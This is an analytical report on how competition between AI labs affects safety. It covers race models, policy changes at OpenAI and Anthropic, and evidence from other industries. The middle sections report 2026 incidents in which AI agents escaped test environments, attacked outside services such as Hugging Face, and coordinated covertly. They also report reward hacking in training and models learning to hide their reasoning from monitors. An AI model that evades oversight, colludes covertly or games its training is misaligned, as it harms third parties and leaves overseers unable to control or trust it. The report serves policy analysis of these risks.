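In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize, Π. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, and the parameter κ sets how much. At κ = 0 the winner is chosen at random, and at a very high κ the first lab to arrive is almost certain to win. Gan uses κ = 0.075 per month, which gives a lab a year ahead of two level rivals a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent when all three are level.

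The central quantity is V, the value of a month, which measures how much one more month of delay reduces hazard. Hazard here is the total risk accumulated over the whole takeoff period. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and V = 1 percent means a month's delay lowers the total by 0.01.

Under a common rule, the labs maximize their combined payoff by accepting another month of delay whenever V is at least r, the monthly discount rate. This rate measures how much less a payoff is worth when it comes a month later. The prize doesn't affect the decision, because one of the labs will win it however slowly they all go.

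A lab racing on its own faces a different calculation. If it alone delays by a month, it removes only V/N of the hazard, where N is the number of labs, and its rivals enjoy the added protection without paying for it. The delay costs the lab r, as before, and also worsens its odds of winning the prize. When all the labs are level, losing a month lowers what a lab expects to earn by a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of everything at stake, or Π/(Π + NB). The lab accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the point at which racing labs settle:

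V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule they settle at V = r.

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and π = 0.5, the racing condition is (3 × 0.25 percent) + (0.075 × 2 × 0.5) = 0.75 percent + 7.5 percent = 8.25 percent a month. A racing lab refuses any month's delay that removes less hazard than that. Under a common rule, labs would accept a month's delay that removed only 0.25 percent, one thirty-third as much.

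π also changes when there are two or four labs, because Gan keeps the prize at three times B and each additional lab adds its own B.

| | Two labs racing | Three labs racing | Four labs racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prize's share of the value at stake (π)** | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 | No effect |
| **Discounting and shared hazard (Nr), % a month** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 (r alone) |
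| **Contest for the prize (κ(N − 1)π), % a month** | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 0 |
| **Hazard a month's delay must remove, %** | 5.0 | 8.25 | 10.6 | 0.25 |
| **Computing power spent on capability research, %** | 11 | 50 | 95 | 0.06 |
| **Takeoff period, months** | 28 | 18 | 15 | 69 |
| **Probability of catastrophe, %** | 53 | 75 | 81 | 6 |

The research share under the common rule is only 0.06 percent of each lab's computing power, but it eventually allows substantial research. This is because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. After 69 months, a lab has almost 3,000 times its original computing power, and 0.06 percent of that is more than everything it started with. The assumption is doubtful, because the revenue and investment that pay for computing power could shrink if labs stopped producing better models.

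A milder rule helps much less. If the labs may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best common rule lengthens the takeoff period to 30 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 47 percent.

In the table, the industry's total danger stays constant as labs join, so adding a lab affects risk only by changing labs' incentives. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, an extra competitor can lead the others to do less research. Total risk still rose with each added lab in the cases Gan calculated, up to five labs.

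### How much depends on the inputs

Gan borrowed or assumed the main inputs rather than measuring them. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the discount rate and the prize's share of the value at stake. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to make the model produce that figure. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if competing labs took 18 months, but it doesn't predict that they will.

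Evidence about market structure is mainly useful for estimating κ. The shifting lead between Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that a head start may be worth less than in a winner-take-most market. If κ is half as large, three racing labs spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability research and take 29 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent. If κ is twice as large, they spend the maximum of 95 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is 81 percent.

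Many people also consider 75 percent far too high. Gan repeats the exercise starting from 25 percent, one group of forecasters' estimate of the probability that misaligned AI will take over by 2100.

| | Starting at 75% | Starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of catastrophe under a common rule** | 6% | 4% |
| **Hazard a month's delay must remove for a racing lab** | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| **Contest's share of the gap, if removed first** | 91% | 69% |
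| **Contest's share of the gap, if removed second** | 39% | 20% |
| **Average of the two** | 65% | 44% |

The gap in the table between the probability of catastrophe under racing and under a common rule has two causes, which reinforce each other. One is the contest for the prize, and the other is the hazard that each lab's speed imposes on the others. In the 75 percent case, removing the contest alone lowers the probability of catastrophe to 12 percent. Keeping the contest but making each lab take into account all the hazard from its own research lowers it to 33 percent. This second change resembles a liability rule that covers only other labs' losses, not the public's.

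At the lower starting point, the hazard imposed on others accounts for slightly more of the gap than the contest does. If the risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the shared hazard are enough to explain why labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, but those researchers were not asked to assume a rapid takeoff, and Gan argues that the probability should be higher if one occurs. Still, critics can blame the contest for most of the danger only if the danger is fairly large to begin with.

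The case for delay also depends on how productive safety research is. Gan sets its productivity to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime could reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. This implies that a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the hazard at every later level of capability. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. Someone who expects safety research to make little progress without more capable models to study could accept Gan's mathematics but reject the conclusion.

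### One lab's restraint, open publication and audits

If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace on its own, the other two reduce their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If one lab alone adopts a milder limit of 10 percent of its computing power, it achieves a similar 30 percent of the reduction that a common rule at that level would.

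Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about how rivals respond. When one lab slows a little, its rivals slow too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of a lab's ordinary business, where N is the number of labs. If the prize is below that threshold, they speed up. With two labs the threshold is zero, so any prize is enough. With three labs it is three times the value of ordinary business, which is exactly the prize Gan assumes, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. With four labs it is eight times. A promise by all the labs to slow down together wouldn't hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

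Open publication does much better, at least in theory. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same knowledge, and none can get ahead by moving faster. Each lab's research also brings forward everyone's arrival and adds to everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs the full hazard against the discount rate, and the labs slow to the pace a common rule would set without anyone imposing it.

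Real publication falls short of this ideal. A lab that publishes after a few months keeps a head start for that long, and a lab that holds back some of its research has a private reason to speed up. Developers who release open weights today share a finished AI model, which is much less than sharing every finding as it occurs. Publication would also help foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. The danger in Gan's model is loss of control, so the model doesn't include the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with the published findings.

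Disclosing progress can raise the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a lab that learns only how close its competitor is may decide to take more risks. Sharing findings is different because it can help the lab that receives them catch up.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed and each lab still gains as much by going faster. The audits might still lower the risk if they led labs to do more safety research. But in the model, if every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, racing labs would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent by taking computing power away from customers. The probability of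 catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if labs also followed a common rule on speed.

That would be a large improvement for an agreement without a speed limit, if audits could bring it about. The model doesn't measure how well audits would work, or whether an auditor could catch a specific dangerous system before it caused harm.

### Where the models conflict

All these models assume that finishing first brings an advantage and that each competitor bears only part of the risk it creates. It follows almost directly that competitors move faster than they would if they set their pace together. The models' agreement is therefore weak evidence that real developers are moving too fast. Stronger evidence has to come from observing whether the assumptions hold in practice.

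The models differ on whether greater danger makes developers slow down. In Gan's model it does, because each developer's own speed adds to the hazard. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* it does not, because the shared risk cancels out of each developer's decision. A developer that believes a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not it takes part will behave as in the second model, however worried it is. Persuading such a developer that AI is dangerous would do little to slow it unless it also came to believe that its own restraint would reduce the risk.

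They also differ in their assumptions about the effect of extra time. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, assumes that a system becomes both better and safer with more development time. The first firm to release gets a larger share of the market, so two competing firms release too early, and adding more firms makes the problem worse. A minimum safety standard can correct this, but a mandatory waiting period makes it worse. Suppose both firms would release after 12 months of work. If the government requires a three-month wait between announcing a model and releasing it, they announce after nine months and still release at 12, with a model that has had three months less work.

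This result depends on the developer having to freeze the model while it waits for review. If the developer could keep fixing problems during the review, the argument for announcing early would be much weaker. A release standard is also better suited to the danger in Qi's model, which comes from unfinished products, than to the danger in Gan's. In Gan's model, a more advanced system is more dangerous, and waiting helps only because safety research continues in the meantime.

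The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share and never change it, so they can't reward restraint or punish a rival that speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their speed at any moment and find that the firms can sometimes pause together. Gan's model also leaves customer revenue out of the labs' objective, so a lab can't profit from a reputation for safety.

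The common rule in Gan's model is the one that would be best for the labs. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would justify going slower still, and what customers and patients would lose by waiting for better AI, which would justify going faster. The 69 months is therefore an estimate, under Gan's assumptions, of how long three companies would take if they could trust one another. A government setting a speed limit in the public interest would have to weigh both and could arrive at a very different number.

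## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

In the race models, a developer takes less care when it fears a rival. The conduct of AI companies since 2023 provides a way to check this assumption, although a company may also rush a release because it is short of money, overconfident or badly organized.

### The chatbot releases of early 2023

By 2021 Google had built a conversational model, LaMDA, but did not release it to the public, partly because false or offensive answers could damage the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Less than ten weeks later, Google announced Bard, a public chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA, and Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine the next day. Google's advertising for Bard contained an error about a space telescope. The Bing chatbot produced threats against some early users and a declaration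 of love to a journalist, so Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

The link between competition and Google's decision to release a chatbot is unusually direct. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. Google had much the same technology before and after ChatGPT, so a technical advance doesn't explain its change of policy. But ChatGPT also showed that millions of people would use a chatbot despite its mistakes. Google might have learned that from its own experiment and released a chatbot anyway, though probably later.

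OpenAI was more patient with its next model, GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was already running a version of GPT-4 in Bing by February, which limited the protection that OpenAI's careful schedule could give.

### Shorter tests and late safety documents

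Complaints from inside OpenAI followed. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, quotes Jan Leike, who resigned as head of alignment in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". That could happen even without rivals, since products would still bring in money. Another safety researcher who left OpenAI blamed competition, writing that even if one lab wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, and "this pushes all to speed up".

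In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, compared with months for earlier models. It linked the change to pressure to release quickly and stay ahead. The Decoder also noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI gave a different explanation for the faster testing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), writing that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up.

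That explanation is plausible for small updates. A company that releases two models a year and tests each for 90 days does 180 days of testing, the same total as if it released six smaller updates and tested each for 30 days. The explanation is weaker for a model much more capable than the last one, because testers need time to find unexpected dangerous abilities.

Some safety documents also came late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the model card, a short account of the model's abilities and tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, its longer equivalent, saying the model was not at the frontier. A late document does not prove that a company skipped the tests, and Google said it had done them, but people were using Gemini 2.5 Pro before outsiders could check Google's work.

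During the same period, companies also added safeguards that cost them money and sometimes annoyed customers. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra protections, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to Anthropic (2026). Under competition in 2025, companies thus shortened tests and strengthened safeguards, and sometimes the same company did both.

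### The escaped agents of 2026

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the most serious known lapse in a developer's internal testing. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI staff later said that for months before the intrusion, the agents had been coordinating through a channel that employees did not know about.

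OpenAI's investigation pointed to training as one cause. In some runs, agents had received rewards after getting around obstacles in ways their trainers did not intend, which can teach a model to do it again. Warning signs also appeared weeks before the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Monitoring was another weakness. OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training and test run in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that its new system covers far more and adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. A company in a race has a reason to avoid such monitoring, because it could use the same computing power for research. But OpenAI's account describes a misjudgment about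 where the danger lay, which a company with no rivals could also make. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close watch on agents' activity was "101 of agent monitoring", which suggests that carelessness is at least as good an explanation as haste.

Other developers had similar incidents that summer. Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet during a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test, according to Rep. Lieu's office, in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Three competitors making comparable mistakes could mean that all of them were rushing, or equally that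 their models had all become too capable for the old test environments at about the same time.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI said that the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Several senior safety staff, including the head of safety systems, had recently left, but their departures don't show that competition was the cause.

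### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Changes to written policies are better evidence, because the companies themselves name competitors as a reason for them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if a rival develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

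To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on the clause when OpenAI published it.

If two companies have such a clause, the requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's stops them from lowering their standards in turn without limit. But the least careful developer can still determine how low the others may go. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous requests and an equally capable rival's block 60 percent, the requirement alone would let OpenAI drop to 61 percent.

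A stricter limit requires that overall risk not meaningfully increase, but a company can meet it too easily if it considers only its own contribution. If ten developers each create an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, together they create a total risk of about 9.6 percent, but each can truthfully say that it raised the total by only about 1 percentage point, from 8.6 percent.

OpenAI justified releasing its Astra model in September 2026 by arguing in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model's safeguards were sufficient in themselves, not by invoking the clause. The clause therefore shows that OpenAI expected pressure from less careful rivals and allowed for it in advance, which is weaker evidence than an actual cut in safeguards would be.

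Anthropic made a larger change to its safety policy. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

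Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic dropped the commitment because it expected to have to choose between pausing and falling behind, but it acknowledged in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

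Anthropic gave other reasons too. Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the U.S. government had moved toward promoting competitiveness over safety, and some of the strictest protections were beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A monopolist could not have met that standard either, but it could have waited until the standard became achievable without losing its position, so competition is still part of this explanation.

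The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an escape clause in a footnote back to the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They concluded that it was better for the company to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it wouldn't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also praised the company's candor but concluded that it was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

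Anthropic did not lower the protections it already had. It added regular public risk reports, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on the risks rivals already pose. It also listed what it would do in three competitive situations. The fourth row of the table below describes a situation the list omits.

| Competitive situation | What Anthropic commits to | Does it promise to delay if necessary? |
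|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed the rivals' overall safety | Yes |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
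| Rivals are close and at least one has weak safety measures | Only the protections it promises whatever rivals do | No |

Critics of competition fear the fourth situation most. Anthropic promises to delay when delay would do it little harm, or when its rivals are also careful. That fits the race models, in which a leader is less careful when the contest is close. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes the list.

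### Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos

Six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic held back its best model, Mythos. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, published on April 7, 2026, says that Anthropic would provide the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios reported that Mythos had found exploitable flaws that had gone undetected for almost two decades in widely used software.

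In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 model because it did not know what harm convincing machine-written text might do. Thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that the danger from Mythos was much more concrete, because anyone with a credit card could have used it to attack every major operating system and browser. On this reading, Anthropic gave up sales to avoid a specific harm to other people, which the externality argument predicts companies will do too rarely.

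Self-interest could also explain Anthropic's decision. Announcing a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity, and giving selected partners access can build valuable relationships with large customers. A company also loses less business by withholding a product when no competitor is about to sell an equivalent. The decision limited sales but not Anthropic's own use of the model. The company had been using an early version internally since February 24, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the system card. If a frontier model is most valuable for building the next one, Anthropic kept most of that value.

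February 24 was also the day the new Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The shared date alone doesn't establish that Anthropic relaxed its rules because it had a stronger model ready, since a policy revision takes time to prepare. Anthropic said its policy did not require it to withhold Mythos. The company's leaders chose to do so, and could have decided otherwise without breaking a promise.

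The full restriction on Anthropic's Mythos lasted about two months. In June, the company released a safer version, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, called the company's approach "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### OpenAI's pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 went further, because they affected development as well as sales.

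| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 20 | Disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after the model left its test environment |
| July 21 | Disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Late July to August | Stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| August 7 | Warned that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities |
| August 18 | Announced the two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
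| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the first of these pauses. The two-week pause and the hold on the large run both applied to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face intrusion and to evidence about Astra, and said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

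The case is good evidence that a written commitment can have some effect. OpenAI had promised in its framework to add safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It then tightened its controls while a competitor continued. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report.

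But OpenAI had reasons to stop that had little to do with its promise. It had just learned that its models could escape from its test environments, and it had to fix those environments. Lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and staff were unhappy. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If Freedman is right, competition for researchers encouraged caution in this case.

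The pause was also narrow, since work on customer products and smaller training runs continued. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, while the largest run was on hold, OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. AI agents were doing a growing share of that work.

OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning about it. In 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that it was still updating the framework on August 18. Critics can reasonably see this as haste. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes much stronger protections than earlier models had, and the company restricted access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity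 abilities.

OpenAI's tests support part of its case. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with the usual safeguards switched off, Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI credits these gains largely to research that began long before the pause, so the results don't show how much the extra weeks contributed or what a few more months would have added.

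Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the intrusion probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At $50 billion in annual revenue, OpenAI would take in the higher amount in less than three hours. Idle staff and delayed research probably cost more, but outsiders cannot know the total. OpenAI could evidently afford a pause of a few weeks, but the cost of that pause is a poor guide to the cost of a year-long one.

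OpenAI halted work on its strongest models again in September, after another escape. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described isolated test environments and close monitoring of internal models as part of the company's normal practice.

### What OpenAI's chief scientist conceded

Three days after Astra's release, Jakub Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*, which warned that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His reasons are largely technical. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and Pachocki reported that the company can rely on this method less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Trainers have to correct those messages, and correcting the reasoning mixed in with them can teach a model to hide its intentions. Models are also getting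 better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more of it without writing it down.

Pachocki came close to describing a prisoner's dilemma firsthand. He said OpenAI continues to direct its research toward AI that improves itself because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". But he did not necessarily think greatly accelerating such research was the right thing for researchers to do collectively, especially in the short term.

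The statement carries more weight than a critic's would because it is awkward for a company that sells frontier models. But it is an incomplete account of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI may want to stay at the frontier to avoid losing to Anthropic or Google, but it may also want to make the discoveries itself and influence how the world uses them. Pachocki cites influence as a reason for OpenAI's early push for computing power. Scientists with that ambition might hurry even without competitors. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, so he did not consider the pressure irresistible.

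A company's lobbying can help show whether its leaders mean what they say. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If competition were all that kept OpenAI from being more cautious, it should welcome an audit requirement that also bound its rivals. Opposing one would suggest that it also objects to the cost or the loss of control, unless it feared that a state's law would miss some competitors or that the audits would be badly designed.

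### Separating rivalry from other causes

AI companies do face pressure from rivals. Anthropic named it as a reason for changing its rules, and Google's reversal in 2023 is hard to explain without it. It is much less certain how much this pressure reduces their caution. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if Anthropic did not exist, and the public cases are a biased sample. Companies announce their pauses and have strong reasons to keep quiet about their shortcuts, while employees who leak to reporters usually do so because they are worried. An uneventful decision to test for another month may never become public.

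Better data would start with a record of when each model was ready for testing, how long and how thoroughly the company tested it, what problems the testers found, and whether managers moved the release date. Researchers could then look at what happened after a competitor's surprise launch. Suppose companies selling a similar product cut their average testing time from 60 days to 40, while companies in other parts of the AI market cut theirs from 60 to 50 over the same period. Better tools or smaller updates could explain the 10-day reduction that both groups had. The further 10-day reduction at companies selling a similar product would be a reasonable estimate of the launch's effect.

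Researchers would need to compare the serious faults that users discovered after release as well as testing time, because a shorter test can be a better one. Internal messages and board minutes could help show why a release date moved and whether anyone objected. Companies rarely publish such records, but a court or regulator could demand them. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access who checks safety practices and reports incidents, could collect some of this evidence as companies made decisions.

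Another test would be to compare the same company at different times. If rivalry is the main cause of haste, a company should test for longer when it is well ahead than when others are catching up. If its testing is equally short in both positions, the more likely causes are its culture, its finances or its confidence in the technology, and removing its competitors would do less to make it careful.

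Even this evidence would mostly show what happens when a rival gets closer or further away. A government considering a single public developer would need to know what happens when there are no domestic rivals, and the AI industry has no recent example of that.

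## When competition makes producers careless and when it makes them careful

Economists have studied how competition affects care in other industries by comparing companies that face more competition with companies that face less, which isn't possible within the AI industry. They find that competition makes producers more careless in some cases and more careful in others.

Competition rewards a company for whatever makes customers choose its product. If customers want a safer product and can recognize one, a careless company loses sales to a careful rival. If they can't tell which product is safer, a company can save money on safety without losing sales, at least until something goes wrong. If a safety measure protects people other than the customer, the customer has little reason to pay for it and may prefer to do without it.

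A single industry can face several of these pressures at once. Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, points out that accidents damage an airline's brand, which gives competing airlines a reason to prevent them. But passengers cannot observe how safe an airline is, so an airline with thin profits may cut spending on safety.

### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to a rival. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company competing with the other to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development and then saw the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also gave a higher payoff in each round, whatever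 the rival did.

| Player's payment for the round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had moved further won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. A winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum set by the researchers (10, 60 or 90 percent). With a maximum of 90 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 60 percent chance of losing everything.

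The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and supported neither of the main predictions the researchers had recorded before collecting data. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. This effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance in the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others.

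The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe than one who was ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

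The experiment also can't show how much rivalry reduces care, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe choices paid better in each round, so people playing alone might have made them too. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the concern about AI is about harm to outsiders. The experiment is more useful as evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking. If company leaders also copy their rivals, one developer's shortcuts could spread to others, and so could its restraint if others can see it.

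In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game and versions of it for three to five players. Models that recalled the rules well could still fail to keep track of the game or calculate expected payoffs. Their choices could also change when the researchers supplied correct arithmetic or changed the form of the answers without changing the rules. The researchers limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested. A language model in this game has no investors, staff or legal duties, so its choices are poor evidence of what a company would do.

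### Scientists racing to publish

Better evidence comes from people who compete in their work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. A public database scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data, which gives an objective measure of how carefully the team worked.

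Hill and Stein estimated each protein's scientific potential from what researchers knew before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were 60 percent more likely to attract competing teams. Scientists finished work on them more than two months faster, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and its quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

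To check whether important proteins are harder to work on, Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of each protein, which reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. They then looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups had much less reason to race, because they published only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for other scientists.

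The publicly funded groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while other scientists rushed them. On low-potential proteins, the two groups' work was similar in quality. From these comparisons, Hill and Stein estimate that competition made high-potential structures 0.4 standard deviations worse. They consider this conservative, because the publicly funded groups may have felt some competition too.

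Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields. They described a hypothetical project and randomly varied how competitive it seemed. Researchers who believed the project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

These results are good evidence that a race can make people less careful even when anyone can look up the quality of their finished work. Most of the reward still went to whoever finished first. Publishing the results of AI safety tests might similarly do little to slow developers if investors and customers kept rewarding the first company to release a better model.

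The publicly funded groups are also a rare example of similar work done without a race. On average, they released a structure about seven months after collecting the data, compared with about 20 months for other scientists, partly because they seldom wrote an accompanying paper. But they also chose simpler proteins, and mapping proteins is a much narrower task than building frontier AI.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Developers can also fix many faults in an AI model later, but they cannot recall an open-weight model or undo a disaster.

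### Customers who want the rules broken

Customers for vehicle emissions tests can easily see what they are getting, and competition makes the problem worse. New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. A driver whose car fails may face an expensive repair, but if a dirty car passes, other people breathe its exhaust. A garage that passes the car can keep a customer who may spend thousands of dollars a year on service and repairs.

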